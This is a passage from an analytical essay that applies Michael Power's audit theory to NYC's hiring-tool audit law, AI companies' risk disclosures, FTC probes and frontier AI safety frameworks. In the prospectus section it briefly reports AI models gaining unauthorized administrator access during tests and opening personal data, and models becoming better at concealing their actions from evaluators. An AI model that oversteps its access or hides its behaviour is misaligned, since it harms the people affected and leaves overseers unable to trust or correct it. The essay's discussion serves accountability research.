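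Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists working with the law between July and December 2023, and their accounts help explain why the audits were so weak. Auditors said that vendors resisted sharing data and that nondisclosure agreements blocked access to it. DCWP gave little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said that, acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so. Some auditors guessed applicants' race and gender from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, arguing that staff from another department counted as independent.

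These interviews cover only the law's first six months, and some of the auditors who had published reports declined to take part. The people interviewed had a business interest in the audits but were still quite critical of the law, which makes their account of its faults more credible than their praise. Still, one auditor said that the law got clients thinking about responsible AI and left them with a single document describing each system. Another said that some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. In those companies, the audit evidently led people to examine the tool more closely.

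The expectations gap that Power describes was present from the start, with public descriptions of the audits much more confident than the data allowed. When the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

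### A regulator that seldom looked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP waited for complaints, and the local news site Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received two. When state auditors tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached DCWP. Even if the hotline had worked, applicants would have had trouble complaining about a tool that nobody had told them about.

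DCWP had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one case of noncompliance. The state auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential issues. These were not proven breaches, and DLA Piper does not say how many companies they involved. But the gap is too large for differences in judgment alone to explain easily. The state auditors blamed DCWP's process. The agency had not used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office.

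DCWP reviewed the published reports, not the tools, which is close to what Power calls the control of control. The state auditors, who were checking DCWP, were one level further away. Their test calls showed what happened to a complaint, so even a distant auditor can gather evidence of outcomes by trying out the system under review. DCWP agreed to most of their recommendations. Some of these call for more written procedures and training, the sort of remedy Power would expect after an audit fails. Another is more promising because it would have DCWP interview people and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

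Stricter enforcement may follow. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, as does DLA Piper, but both firms sell services to employers concerned about enforcement. Changes at DCWP are better evidence. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws.

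In May 2026, Hoodline reported on a City Council bill that would create an AI oversight office with its own online complaint portal. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would cover tools that do not play the predominant role in a decision, and would let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers.

Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that exclude a group without good reason, even unintentionally. Local Law 144 depends on that protection because it sets no minimum ratio. If that protection weakens, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to fix the tool that produced it.

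### How much of this is decoupling

An employer that publishes nothing usually has no audited paperwork that could differ from its practice, so "avoidance" describes its failure better than "decoupling". The exception is an employer that claims on paper that its managers make the decisions when they actually follow the tool's ranking. Nobody knows how common this is. If managers do start deciding for themselves, the law has changed hiring, but not necessarily for the better, because people can be more biased than the tool they overrule.

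Only some of the published audits show decoupling. An audit that uses randomly generated scores is a very clear example, because the employer can satisfy the auditor even though the calculation includes none of its real decisions. A pooled audit with almost none of the employer's own applicants is nearly as clear. Missing data on race and sex is a different problem, since applicants may have good reasons not to answer and there is a limit to what an honest auditor can do about it. An accurate audit that reports a ratio of 0.70 is not decoupled either, even if the employer ignores it, because it describes the tool correctly and the law does not require anyone to act on it.

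At DCWP, decoupling happened inside the regulator. The agency had a workbook that set out how to check audits, but its staff reviewed audits without using it. State auditors noticed this when they compared the written procedure with the reviews. Power's theory explains why the workbook went unused better than it explains why the state auditors found out.

The case supports Power's view that a law requiring evidence of outcomes can still produce documents that contain little of it, particularly if employers choose whether they are covered, auditors have wide freedom over the data and nobody checks the result. It gives less support to his picture of a society with too many audits. Most of the employers that the students searched had published none, which fits the view that AI has too little risk management. Because the city's law had a narrow scope, no minimum ratio and weak enforcement, the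 case cannot show how a stricter audit law would perform.

None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes this impossible to know, because the published audits come from an unknown and probably unrepresentative share of the tools in use. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 2023 and 2024 reports in only 13 cases. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and the lack of version numbers made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

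To find out, researchers would need data that does not depend on what employers choose to publish. They could, for example, send matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and in similar cities without such a law, and compare how often each group of applicants gets an interview. This method cannot produce figures from before July 2023, so a comparison over time would have to rely on older experiments or employment records. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires one new study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The law's title does not mention applicants, so the study may leave out people whom a hiring tool rejected.

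## Primary and secondary risk: managing harm and managing blame

Power's *The Risk Management of Everything* centers on the distinction between primary and secondary risk. Primary risk is the risk of the harm that an organization is responsible for preventing. Secondary risk is the risk that the organization or professional will face blame, liability or lost reputation. New York employers who kept a bias audit private for fear of a lawsuit were managing a secondary risk, rather than the primary risk that a biased tool would harm applicants. At the invented hospital, the primary risk is that the model misses a patient with sepsis, and the secondary risks include a lawsuit and the medical director's dismissal.

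The distinction came out of accounting. Auditors first used "audit risk" to mean problems in a client's business or in the audit itself that could lead them to approve seriously misstated accounts. They later used it to cover the money and reputation they would lose if that happened, too. Power worried that other professions, insurers and governments were making the same change, although the public relies on them to deal with primary risks.

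### From blame to disclaimers

Power's 2004 lecture argues from five premises, starting with pressures from outside the organization. Customers, courts, journalists and politicians demand more of organizations than they used to, and look for someone to blame when things go wrong. The damage to the organization can be far out of proportion to the event. In 1995, Shell planned to dispose of Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, at sea. Calculations showed that this would harm the environment least, but Shell had not explained them to the public. Campaigners organized a boycott of its filling stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money.

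Internal control, meaning the checks an organization runs on its own work, used to interest few people other than accountants. It then became public and documented. Lawmakers and regulators tended to respond to each scandal by asking for more of these checks and more reporting on them. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act required directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on them. Such systems also assign each risk to someone, which makes it easy to identify who was responsible for it after a failure.

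Anyone who might have to answer for departing from the procedure then has good reason to guard against blame by keeping proof that they followed it. No firm gains by giving up its defensive paperwork alone, because it would be exposed to blame while its competitors remained protected.

The fourth premise is that attention moves from primary to secondary risk, since time and money spent on self-protection cannot be spent on preventing harm. Rowe's *Is risk management dangerous?*, a sympathetic response to Power in a finance trade magazine, gives the example of the year 2000 computer problem. Most people close to the systems thought a modest effort would be enough, but no company could risk a visible failure. Rowe imagined a manager pointing to £30 million of spending and saying, "No-one can say we didn't take the problem seriously."

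Finally, professionals hide their honest judgments behind disclaimers. Power observed that universities' references for students had become so bland that employers hired consultants to investigate applicants instead. The press expected that accountants and lawyers would report clients to protect themselves under new British money laundering rules. Each rule might be reasonable, but together they "force opinion formation underground" or into coded language. The public then loses access to expert opinion when it most needs it.

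The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the fourth, because a person can also guard against blame by preventing the harm, and then self-protection does not reduce safety. The final premise rests on a few anecdotes, although most people who have read a reference letter will probably recognize what Power means.

### A politics of uncertainty

Power's remedy was a "politics of uncertainty", in which people would acknowledge beforehand that failure is possible and accept afterwards that not every failure deserves blame. Professionals would still answer for dishonesty, but the public would tolerate a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. Organizations would let staff report mistakes without fear, experiment instead of merely complying, and question whether their controls helped. Power doubted that changes to liability law, such as safe harbors, would achieve much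 alone, because defensive habits had become part of how organizations worked.

Power admitted that these proposals were idealistic and incomplete. One gap is that whoever decides whether a failed judgment was reasonable will want to know what the professional knew and considered at the time, and a written record is the easiest way to show this. A more forgiving public could therefore still demand a lot of paperwork, though professionals would have less reason to write it defensively.

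*Organized Uncertainty* puts less emphasis on the fear of blame and more on the demand for proof. Life insurers can calculate risks from long records of deaths. In enterprise risk management, which covers every kind of risk to an organization, managers are expected to assign a probability and an impact even to dangers without such records, including damage to reputation. Power argues that this practice survives because it lets organizations show that they have done "everything that is reasonable". In his view, producing this proof matters more than any inspection by outsiders. This extends the 2004 argument to organizations that nobody is criticizing, since they too must look well governed.

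Magne reviewed the book in 2011 and found its argument hard to dismiss, but he wanted to see field studies of how organizations manage risk. He also noted that most of the examples came from finance, and that measuring risk in the food industry or heavy industry seemed a very different problem. The book is therefore better evidence of why risk management spread than of how it affects safety.

### When a firm buys only documents

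An invented example shows how self-protection can displace safety work even when everyone is honest. All amounts are in millions. A firm sells a product that has a 2 percent chance of causing harm that would cost society 500. The firm would bear 50 of this through damages and lost business, or only 10 if it could show a documented process. It can pay 0.4 for a fix that halves the chance of harm, 0.4 for the documentation, or 0.8 for both.

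The firm's expected cost is the chance of harm multiplied by the firm's loss, plus its spending. With the fix alone, for example, this is 1 percent of 50, plus 0.4, or 0.9. The expected cost to society is the same calculation with the full loss of 500 in place of the firm's 50.

| The firm buys | Chance of harm | Firm's loss if harm occurs | Spending | Firm's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
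|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| The fix | 1% | 50 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Documents | 2% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10.4 |
| Both | 1% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

The firm buys only the documents, which is the cheapest choice for the firm and the most expensive for society. Without the documents, the fix would reduce the firm's expected loss by 0.5, which is more than it costs. Once the firm has them, the fix saves it only 0.1, so the fix is no longer worth buying.

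If the documents gave no protection, buying them alone would cost the firm 1.4 and buying both would cost 1.3, so it would buy only the fix. Even if they gave partial protection, at these prices buying documents instead of the fix would save the firm money only if they reduced its loss to less than 25. The result therefore depends on how much credit courts, customers and regulators give for paperwork, which Power did not measure.

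### When fear of blame pays for safety

Power conceded that primary and secondary risk may be identical for an organization whose main asset is its reputation. The accounting firm Andersen collapsed because of what a few employees had done. Such a firm protects itself best by doing good audits. In the example, its clients would leave after a failure regardless of what the file contained, so its loss would remain at 50 and it would buy the fix.

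This concession has limits because, as Power pointed out, blame still threatens individuals inside such a firm. A manager who fears for her job may prefer to document a problem thoroughly even when the firm would be better off if she fixed it. Reputation also depends on what outsiders believe. To protect its reputation in 1995, Shell would have had to choose a disposal method that its critics preferred but that was worse for the environment according to the calculations. Primary and secondary risk coincide only when outsiders can recognize a harm and trace it to the organization that caused it.

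More blame can also lead to more safety, even if documents still reduce the firm's loss by the same proportion. Suppose public anger multiplies that loss by five, to 250 without documents and 50 with them. The firm's expected cost is then 5.0 if it buys neither, 2.9 with the fix alone, 1.4 with documents alone and 1.3 with both. It therefore buys both, which halves the chance of harm. Power's first premise, that organizations face more blame, can thus work against his conclusion.

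There is some evidence on each side. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a case in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit published them. In cybersecurity, by contrast, disclosures became less informative. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but this link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued guidance in 2011 that led companies to give warnings regardless of how exposed they were.

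The difference is probably due to what the companies had to publish. A mine's safety record is hard to improve without making the mine safer or falsifying the record, but any company can add a paragraph about hackers without improving its security.

An organization may well spend money on a safety file both to reduce harm and to avoid blame, and outsiders cannot see its motives. But they can check whether the file's contents depend on the danger, as the contents of the cyber warnings did before 2011 and did less afterwards. They can also compare outcomes at organizations that spent different amounts. Rowe did this informally when he noted that areas that had ignored the year 2000 problem suffered no major failures either, and concluded that much of the spending was wasted. The comparison is sensible, but those areas may have had simpler systems or benefited from repairs that others had paid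 for.

Another clue is which harms an organization writes about. If it covers dangers that could cost it money but omits equally serious ones that would harm only other people, it is choosing what to include based on secondary risk. Investor filings are a good place to look for this because companies publish them every year in a similar form.

### What AI companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The researchers then read the AI warnings of 50 companies and found an average of eleven sentences per filing about legal risks, eight about competition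 and five about risks to society. Large technology companies often attributed dangers to misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part in them. The researchers also found that vague, standard wording was common, but they did not measure it systematically.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared such warnings with 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm, checking whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. Two of the incidents, both from November 2024, involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

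Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to elections or to the supply of reliable news. Half of all incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Only 1 percent of incidents led to a revision that mentioned them, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent.

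Language models did most of the sorting, but they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Even if a warning about any AI harm at all counted as a match, 26 percent of the incidents would remain uncovered.

Neither study uses Power's terms, so applying them here is an extrapolation. One would expect this pattern in documents about secondary risk, but the law requires companies to write such documents, because it defines importance from the investor's point of view. The figures are therefore not evidence that Alphabet or any other company ignores other harms internally, though they do show that a reader who takes these filings as an account of AI's dangers will miss most of the harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest two remedies: requiring companies to report harms to others in their own right, or having public authorities hold companies accountable for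 those harms, which would make them matter to investors.

One study they cite found that share prices fell less after an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. This resembles the invented firm, whose documents reduced its loss from 50 to 10. But investors who had read the warning may already have priced in the risk, in which case the disclosure informed them without protecting the company.

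Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus is a harder case for Power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus contains 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because the models have become better at concealing what they are doing.

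Power predicted blander language than this. Self-protection could still explain some of it, since investors can sue a company that omits an important risk from its prospectus but are unlikely to sue one for listing too many. The description of the break-in is more specific than a disclaimer needs to be. But *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that such incidents were already drawing scrutiny by then. Leaving them out would therefore have been difficult.

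In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats even catastrophic harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti wants it to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. He runs a register of such harms and so has a stake in the proposal, but his description of the prospectus fits what Allmendinger and colleagues found in other companies' filings.

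Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a further warning that the company's position on safety could attract "disproportionate regulatory action". A company facing these risks has reason to disclose more to investors while saying less to everyone else.

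### Subpoenas and candor inside the companies

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed internal documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

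Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Fear of blame could therefore lead to safer designs.

The FTC had already ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measured, tested and monitored their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). That inquiry used a power to study markets, and the agency generally publishes a report after such a study (Insurance Journal, 2025). The 2026 demands, by contrast, gather evidence for possible litigation. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that several states had also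 subpoenaed OpenAI in June over user safety. Engineers who document problems now have more reason to think that lawyers may read what they write.

Suppose an engineer finds that a safeguard fails in 30 of 100 attempts to get around it. She could write a memo that gives this figure and describes the attempts that succeeded, or she could write that "further evaluation may be beneficial". If the company has advertised the safeguard as reliable, or promised in its safety framework to maintain it, the precise memo is evidence that it knew otherwise. The company can remove this conflict by repairing the safeguard, making more modest claims or teaching its engineers to write vaguely. But if the engineers write vaguely, the colleagues who have to repair the safeguard lose the information they need.

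The FTC's demands could push companies toward managing harm or toward managing blame. Because the agency asked for safety records and marketing materials together, its staff can compare what a company knew with what it told customers, which makes careless advertising riskier. A company with no records of its tests will also find it hard to defend its claims. In the same month, a White House task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced that AI companies must report and remedy incidents immediately. This makes it riskier for companies to stay silent about incidents, but it also gives them a reason to define "incident" narrowly. The effect depends largely on whether investigators treat an early, frank report of a problem as a sign of good faith or as an admission. Power's politics of uncertainty would require them to treat it as good faith, at least where the company then acted on the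 report.

There appears to be no study of how such pressure affects candor inside AI companies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from acknowledging their systems' limitations, but they did not test this. Public filings cannot answer the question because lawyers review them before publication. A researcher with access to a company could compare its automatic test logs with its engineers' written reports from before and after October 2026. If the logs contained as many failures as before but the reports described fewer of them, or described them less precisely, the engineers would have become more guarded. If the reports covered more of the logged failures and the company repaired them sooner, the pressure would have improved both the records and the safeguards.

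## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers as a test

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its most capable models and acting on the results. If an engineer finds that a safeguard fails in 30 of 100 attempts to get around it, for example, the framework should determine what happens next. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Developers pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write these frameworks, and eleven other companies now have one.

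The frameworks share a basic design. The developer sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards if a model has it or if the tests cannot rule it out. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model, and the developer publishes a report.

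These frameworks are a harder test of Power's argument than the hiring audits, because the worst harms they cover have not happened. Unlike a hospital, which can count the patients with sepsis its model missed, a developer cannot count the epidemics its safeguards prevented. Nearly all the outcome evidence therefore has to come from tests of the models and the safeguards.

### One threshold in Anthropic's policy

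The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers existing types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy gives a science degree as an example of a basic background. It does not define "significantly", and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the company decides what its test results mean.

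For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep certain safeguards in place whatever its competitors do. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's files against theft. It recommends a standard for the whole industry, which is to have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

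Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. Staff draft the report and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company does not wait for the next Risk Report to release a model, but it publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

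| Step | Record it leaves | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | A description of the dangerous ability | Process |
| Test the model | Results on weapons-related tasks | Outcome |
| Add safeguards | A list of the protections in place | Process |
| Attack the safeguards | Results of attempts to get around them | Outcome |
| Decide | Approval by two executives | Process |
| Publish | A report with results, reasoning and redactions | Both |
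| Review once a year | A third party's finding on whether the company followed its procedures | Process |

Anthropic's framework produces more evidence about outcomes than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires, but the yearly review does not cover most of it. Anthropic says the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Power did not write about AI developers, but this review is a clear example of what he calls the control of control.

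An outsider must examine the reasoning itself in only two situations: when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, and when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits so much that an independent safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer would see a nearly complete report and could publish any disagreement, so the review is a real check on substance. Anthropic says it wants to make such reviews routine but that no well-established organizations exist to carry them out.

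A count of procedural breaches can reveal little about how serious they are. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it fell short in four ways during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. That is more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, but a procedural review could record each as one breach. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

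Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. If that is right, this was colonization, because the schedule had reshaped the work it was supposed to protect. But the company also benefited from the looser schedule, and no outsider confirmed its explanation.

### What the law checks

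A law can require checks on how dangerous a model is, whether the developer's safety framework is adequate, or whether the developer follows it. The European Union's rules require some of each. The AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security, explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), signatories are presumed to conform to the Act. By January 2026, most leading developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

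Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and reassess it at least once a year. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they cannot find qualified ones. This last duty is aimed at the risk itself, but the exception could weaken it considerably while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, focuses on whether developers adhere to their own safety frameworks. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Because the law lets developers choose most of what they promise, a company can reduce its secondary risk, here the risk of a fine, by promising less.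 Vague promises also make violations harder to catch.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar model. It too requires large developers to publish a framework, and they must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California also requires incident reports. Incident reports are evidence of outcomes, and they could matter more than the frameworks if regulators compare them with what the developer predicted.

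The framework that the public reads may not be the legally enforceable one. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and any fine in California would presumably depend on that document.

### What the graders read

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0 percent for a practice it does not mention, 25 percent for one it partly addresses and 75 percent for one it addresses in substantial detail, and wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will".

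The twelve companies' median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision any of them had written for each criterion would score 54 percent. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining who decides whether to proceed and how, but none reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

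The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, takes a broader approach. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including published test results, whistleblower policies and research. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the letter grades, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

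| Company | SaferAI, whole framework | SaferAI, governance | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F |

No company scored above a C- for its preparations to keep control of extremely capable AI. The institute also concluded that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

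Both gradings rely mostly on what companies write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or with auditors too inexperienced to notice one. They also point out that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Conversely, a company with strong private practices and a thin framework would score too low.

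The Index uses more evidence about outcomes because it includes benchmark results, but it also uses companies' own answers to a survey. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). The experts choose their own weights, and readers cannot see how far they disagreed because their individual grades are confidential. eWeek warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

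Rankings also depend on what the graders count. SaferAI put Meta at 21 percent, just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study. The scores are still a fair guide to how much a company has promised, which a reader needs to know before asking whether it kept its word.

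### Promises that change

A score goes out of date when a company rewrites its framework, which happens often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and recorded whether each of 710 commitments became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. He then checked whether a reader would learn about the change from the company's own explanation of the revision.

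The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of them, named only the general topic of 134, and did not mention the other 118. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research read "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

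Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The three-quarters figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments, 57 of which came from Meta's 2026 revision. If these are included, the share falls to slightly less than half of all changes.

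Language models did much of the sorting, and no one besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' labels often differed from his on whether an announcement was clear or only partial, but matched his much more closely on which changes a company had not mentioned at all. A second pair of models produced similar overall figures.

Zhu interprets the pattern as decoupling, since an organization that displays a formal structure to outsiders tends to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. He does not claim that anyone intended this. Decoupling in Power's sense is a gap between an organization's documents and its practice, but Zhu compared documents only with other documents. A company's engineers may have worked as before after it relaxed its text, or done less even though the text stayed the same.

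The study is stronger evidence about the law. California requires a developer to publish a justification for material changes within 30 days, and the EU Code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every change. Companies failed to clearly announce 60 percent of changes in the three revisions Zhu examined from before 2026, and 67 percent in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet that it helped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, in February 2026.

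### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Until that revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had been "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 removed both this commitment and the plan to specify ever stricter safeguards for future models. For instance, Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect against theft by hostile states, but no longer promises to do so alone.

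Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk.

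Williams and Freund report a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic's own log provides some support for this. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

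Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a likely cause. If computing power and better methods normally make AI nine times more capable in a year by some measure, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Suppose instead that other sources of progress weaken, so that the yearly gain would be threefold without AI researchers but remains ninefold with them. AI has then doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, since 3 × 3 = 9. Under the July definition, this alone does not cross the threshold, because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic argues that steady progress gives less reason to expect a sudden leap. This is reasonable, but the definition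 also determines when outside review becomes mandatory and when the promises to delay apply.

Critics focus on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. The AI Safety Index's experts said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, calling this a "moving goalpost". The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. One of the experts, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

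Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were critical at first but became more favorable. They point out that the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, so the promise had never been unconditional. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

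The dispute depends partly on how a developer measures its own contribution to the risk. In a hypothetical example, five companies could each release a model without safeguards. The first release creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and each further release adds 0.1 percentage points, so the chance is 1.4 percent if all five go ahead. Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would reduce the chance by only 0.1 points. If all five held back, they would remove the whole 1.4 percent, but none of them counts that in its own assessment.

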